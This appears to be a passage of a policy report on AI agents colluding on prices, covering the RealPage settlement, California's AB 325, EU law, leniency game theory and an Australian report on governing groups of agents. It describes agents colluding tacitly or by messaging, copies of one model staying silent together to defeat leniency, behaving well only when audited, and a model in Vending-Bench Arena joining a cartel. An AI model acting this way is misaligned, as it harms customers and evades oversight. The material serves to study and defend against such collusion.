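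The judgment in the RealPage settlement decides no question of fact or law, and its restrictions apply to RealPage, not to other developers. Two readings of the settlement therefore go too far. RealPage's side said the settlement would "bless" the legality of its products, according to The Real Deal (2025). A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) called it a green light for algorithmic price-fixing across the economy.

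The RealPage settlement shows that the American authorities distinguish between competitors' private data and public data. RealPage may go on using public data, including asking rents. If competing shops gave one agent service their private sales figures and it set prices for all of them, the case would look much like RealPage. Separate agents that read one another's public prices would fall outside the settlement's terms.

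California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, goes somewhat further. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The definition doesn't require the data to be private, so a language model that two shops use to set prices might qualify. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or other unlawful combination, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendation. It would still be legal for two agents to learn independently to match prices.

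AB 325's more important change may be procedural. In federal courts, a plaintiff can't bring a cartel case by alleging only that competitors' prices moved together, because the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision requires facts that suggest an agreement. Under AB 325, a complaint under California's antitrust law must still make an agreement plausible, but it needn't allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs should therefore get far enough to demand documents, which for AI agents would include prompts and message logs.

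### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Competitors can break it without promising each other anything, if contact between them reduces the uncertainty about how each will behave. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system used the system to tell travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court may presume that agencies which knew of the message took part in a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices, because the algorithm remains under its control.

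Agents that collude by messaging each other would expose their owners to liability, but agents that only adapt to public prices would not, because Article 101 leaves firms free to respond intelligently to what competitors do. According to Clark and Ershov, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, suggested two changes in 2018 in case evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. Firms accused of unlawful pricing might have to prove that their algorithm did not contribute to it, and liability might extend to the outside experts who supplied the algorithm. Shifting the burden of proof would encourage firms to keep good records, but it would be hard on a small shop that rents an agent it cannot examine.

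### Anti-cartel tools and their assumptions about people

Authorities have fought human cartels with more than prohibitions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort the tools into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. The mapping is conceptual, and they did not test it. Each tool relies on something that is usually true of people and firms but may not be true of agents:

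| Tool | What it assumes | Whether agents meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | The offender feels the loss and can't easily become someone else | The owner does; an agent often doesn't |
| Leniency for informers | Members know they are in a cartel and fear that a partner will confess | Uncertain, especially among copies of one model |
| Monitoring and auditing | Plotters leave traces, and honest rivals act differently from one another | Agents leave better traces, but honest copies act alike |
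| Market design | Collusion needs a view of what rivals do | Mostly, though copies may reach the same price unseen |
| Governance | Officials and staff value their careers and keep their word | The people around the agents do |

Courts can punish individuals as well as firms for collusion. After an Australian cartel in waste services, a court fined both companies and gave their former chief executives criminal sentences and five-year bans on managing corporations. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reward, removing some of its tools, or excluding it from a market temporarily or permanently. They cite a simulation in which learning programs were penalised whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Those programs learned from every round, but a language-model agent whose underlying model stays fixed will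 respond only if it reads about the penalty or notices the lost profit and adjusts. Its developer can also release a slightly altered version and claim that it is a new agent, so it is safer to penalise the owner.

An auditor can rerun agents with a suspicious message removed, which is impossible with a meeting of executives. Idowu and colleagues also propose random audits, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The hardest part of auditing is telling coordination from similarity, the same baseline problem that detectors face.

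Market designers can make collusion harder by limiting what sellers know about one another. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut its partners without their noticing in time to retaliate. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping lines to stop announcing price increases they weren't bound to make, because such announcements could serve as signals. Germany, by contrast, requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which helps drivers compare them but also lets pricing software track every competitor. A marketplace for agents could show customers everything while delaying or aggregating what sellers see of one another, though a seller's agent could pose as a customer.

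New sellers can also break up coordination. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap brands until a fourth company entered the market in 2012. They also cite research in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. A hundred new sellers that all run the same model might add much less competition than a hundred that run different models.

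Signed declarations work on people because signing a false one can be prosecuted as perjury, but an agent that falsely promises not to collude faces no such threat. Its owner could instead certify what the agent was instructed to do and which tests it passed. Idowu and colleagues also want the team that tunes agents for performance to have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion. This rule applies to people in the company, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about agents.

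### Leniency among copies of one model

Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The offer works by making members distrust one another, since each knows that another may confess first.

Suppose two agents will each earn a further 100 if their cartel continues. If one reports, it keeps nothing but pays no fine, and the other pays 600. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and loses 300 on average. The payoffs to one agent are:

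| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay silent | 100 | −600 |
| Report | 0 | −300 |

The agent does better by making the same choice as its partner, whether that is staying silent or reporting. It should report once it puts the chance that its partner will report above 25%. Silence becomes less attractive if the authority might also discover the cartel by itself, and once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six, reporting is better whatever the partner does. Immunity alone therefore doesn't make reporting the best choice in every case, and leniency depends on credible detection.

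If the agents are perfect copies in the same situation, and each expects the other to decide as it does, only two outcomes remain: both stay silent (100) or both report (−300). The copies therefore prefer silence, and raising the fine only makes reporting less attractive. They would prefer to report only if the chance of discovery exceeded two in three, instead of one in six.

The authority could add a reward for the first agent to report. The reward would have to exceed 800 to give perfect copies a reason to report. But the fine on the other agent is only 600, so the pair would make more than 200 by forming a cartel and reporting it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might do this repeatedly, taking turns to report.

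An agent might reject this reasoning because it believes its copy's decision doesn't depend on its own. It would then go back to estimating how likely betrayal is, and the 25% threshold would apply. Decision theorists disagree about which way of thinking is right, but a regulator only needs to know how the models behave, and there is little evidence about that. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies betrayed one another at the same moment, which suggests that copies won't always cooperate with each other. In the Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 4.8 considered that a partner might report it and joined the cartel anyway. The safest prediction is that copies will tend to stay silent together or confess together. A direct test would offer the same leniency terms to cartels of copies and to cartels of different models.

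Existing leniency programmes deal with firms, and two firms that use the same model are still separate, each with its own fear of punishment and its own lawyers. Leniency can therefore work between owners if they find out what their agents have agreed. It does nothing about tacit collusion, because a firm has no reason to seek immunity for something legal. A marketplace that bans tacit collusion in its own rules could offer leniency, but the agents might have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues call leniency particularly effective against tacit collusion, but also acknowledge that an agent may collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing that it is colluding.

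One proposal does not rely on confessions. If a seller undercuts a high price and the others cut their prices to punish it, the authority makes up the revenue the first seller loses. Sellers that trust this guarantee have a reason to cut first, and in theory the price falls to the competitive level without the authority having to pay. In practice, someone would have to distinguish price cuts meant as punishment from ordinary competition.

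### Attribution

A court judging collusion between AI agents needs to know which agent did what and whom the agent was acting for. Idowu and colleagues treat attribution as a problem for almost every tool, pointing out that no one can easily say which of a model's weights, or which episode in its training, produced a collusive outcome. A court doesn't usually need that information, just as it doesn't need to know which neurons led an executive to fix a price.

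*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three reasons investigators may fail to find the agent that caused a harm. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Investigators may also find the agent but not its principal, for example because several people shared one account.

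Better records help with all of these except the missing decisive step. Suppose five firms' agents each draw 30 units of water, 150 in total, from a reservoir that can safely supply 100. If any one firm had taken nothing, the other four would still have taken 120 and done damage, so no single firm can be shown to have made the difference. An agreement that gave each firm a quota of 20 would solve this, because all five would be in breach.

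### The Australian report and its four practices

The fullest government-funded guidance on such problems is this same report, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on its website on 10 August 2026. Its cover names the country's AI Safety Institute, but Alistair Reid and four colleagues wrote it at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that the department paid for the work. The report has no legal force, and the department doesn't guarantee its accuracy or commit itself to any course of action. It offers a selection of controls from which each organisation can choose according to its risks, without prescribing any or making policy recommendations.

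Reid's team holds that many agents need different governance from one because failures can arise from interaction alone, with no single agent to correct, and because one agent's mistake can spread. For much the same reasons, good agents don't guarantee a good group. Much of what managers already know still applies, such as having one person request a payment and another approve it, but the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent.

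Four practices come under particular strain:

- Attribution gets harder because the record of a task is scattered over several agents.
- Authorisation has to cover delegation. An agent without permission to make a payment may ask one that has it, and the second may assume that someone approved the request.
- Oversight suffers because people have more messages to read and must piece together a decision from several conversations.
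- Evaluation has to cover the whole system as well as each agent.

The report then divides deployments by the least amount of common governance that two interacting agents share:

| Tier | Who can set rules | What can newly go wrong | Examples of controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Misread requests, shared mistakes, sub-agents that keep running | Fixed forms for requests, narrower permissions at each delegation, a shutdown that also stops sub-agents |
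| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreement or a marketplace's terms | Collusion, deceptive bargaining, unauthorised deals | Shared definitions and identities, signed logs, joint tests, automatic pauses |
| Open environments | Nobody, beyond voluntary standards | Fake identities, corrupted shared tools | Narrow tasks, distrust of every counterpart, spending limits, signed tools |

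Each tier adds dangers to those of the tier before, while each organisation controls less. A firm can also move to another tier without noticing, for example when customers start sending their own agents to a customer-service agent built to talk to people.

The team's interviews with industry suggest that most of this has yet to happen. In mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents deliberately outside of coding, and customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks. The interviews covered a selection of companies, so they may have missed more adventurous ones.

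### One purchasing agent in three settings

In one of the report's examples, a company uses an agent to buy server hardware. Suppose the company starts with only its own agents. An employee asks an office assistant for new servers, and the assistant sends the purchasing agent a form with fields for quantity, delivery date and budget. If the budget is blank, the purchasing agent stops and asks, whereas it might have guessed if the request had been in ordinary prose. Each agent has its own identity and a named employee who is responsible for it, and the log records who asked for what. If something goes wrong, the company can stop every agent involved.

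The report's example is set one tier up, in a marketplace where the agent negotiates with suppliers' agents. The company authorises it to spend $20,000. Negotiations last several days, during which someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If this had happened inside the company, a manager could have cancelled the order. But another firm is now relying on it, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Rechecking the limit just before the agent committed would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have let someone reverse it.

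The suppliers' agents may also be colluding to keep prices high. The report proposes that sellers monitor their agents' reasoning and, if it shows collusion, inform the marketplace and withdraw the agents. Sellers gain from high prices, so the marketplace has to make this compulsory. As a backup, the marketplace would watch for matching price increases and automatically suspend the agents. A short pause while someone checks the sellers' costs would be fairer to honest sellers than suspension.

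Sharing monitoring data can also conflict with competition law. The report proposes that sellers share this data with the marketplace so that it can spot patterns across all of them. If the data includes private prices or plans, and any of it flows back into the sellers' pricing, the marketplace will have built something like the system that the Justice Department challenged in RealPage. The data should go to a monitor that sets no prices and shares nothing with competitors.

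In the third setting, the purchasing agent looks for a supplier on the open web. It chooses one whose excellent reviews come from a Sybil attack, pays, and never receives the servers. No marketplace can suspend the supplier, and the company may not know whom to sue. The report's main advice is to limit in advance what the agent can lose, or to stay out of such environments. The infrastructure that might make them safer, such as reliable registries of agents and their owners, is still largely immature.

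### What binds today and who pays

Most of the specific guidance for groups of agents is voluntary, while the binding rules are general:

| Source | Status in October 2026 | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Binding US law | No agreements in restraint of trade, with or without software |
| AB 325 | Binding in California | No common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and no coercion to follow one |
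| Article 101 | Binding EU law | No agreements or concerted practices that restrict competition |
| RealPage judgment | Binds RealPage | Limits on data and product features, under a monitor |
| Marketplace terms | Bind members by contract | Whatever the operator has written |
| Mapping of anti-cartel tools | Research | Nothing |
| Australian report | Advice | Nothing |

None of these laws requires a firm to test its pricing agent alongside its rivals' agents, or to keep logs that investigators can combine with another firm's. A marketplace can require both in its terms, and for now this is the quickest way to make the Australian report's suggestions binding.

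When AI agents of several firms cause harm together, the agents can't be liable because they are not legal persons. If the firms took part in a price-fixing agreement, American law lets a victim recover three times the whole overcharge from any one of them, and EU law generally makes each firm liable for the full damage. The victim doesn't have to work out how much each agent contributed. If the agents colluded tacitly, cartel law makes nobody pay, and customers bear the loss.

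Liability for other kinds of harm depends first on the contract. In the marketplace example, the buyer is responsible for its agent's purchase unless the terms let the buyer withdraw. Someone outside the contract would usually have to show that a particular firm was careless and that this caused the damage, which is hard when logs are incomplete or the damage has several causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, will help some victims. It treats software as a product and allows a joint claim against several companies when defects in their products make them liable for the same damage. But it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so it does not cover overcharges.

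Firms that put agents into a shared market could agree in advance how to divide such losses, and the Australian report lists liability among the issues a federated agreement should settle. Victims outside the agreement would still need someone to sue. The market's operator could accept liability to them and then recover what it pays from its members, whose identities and logs it already has.
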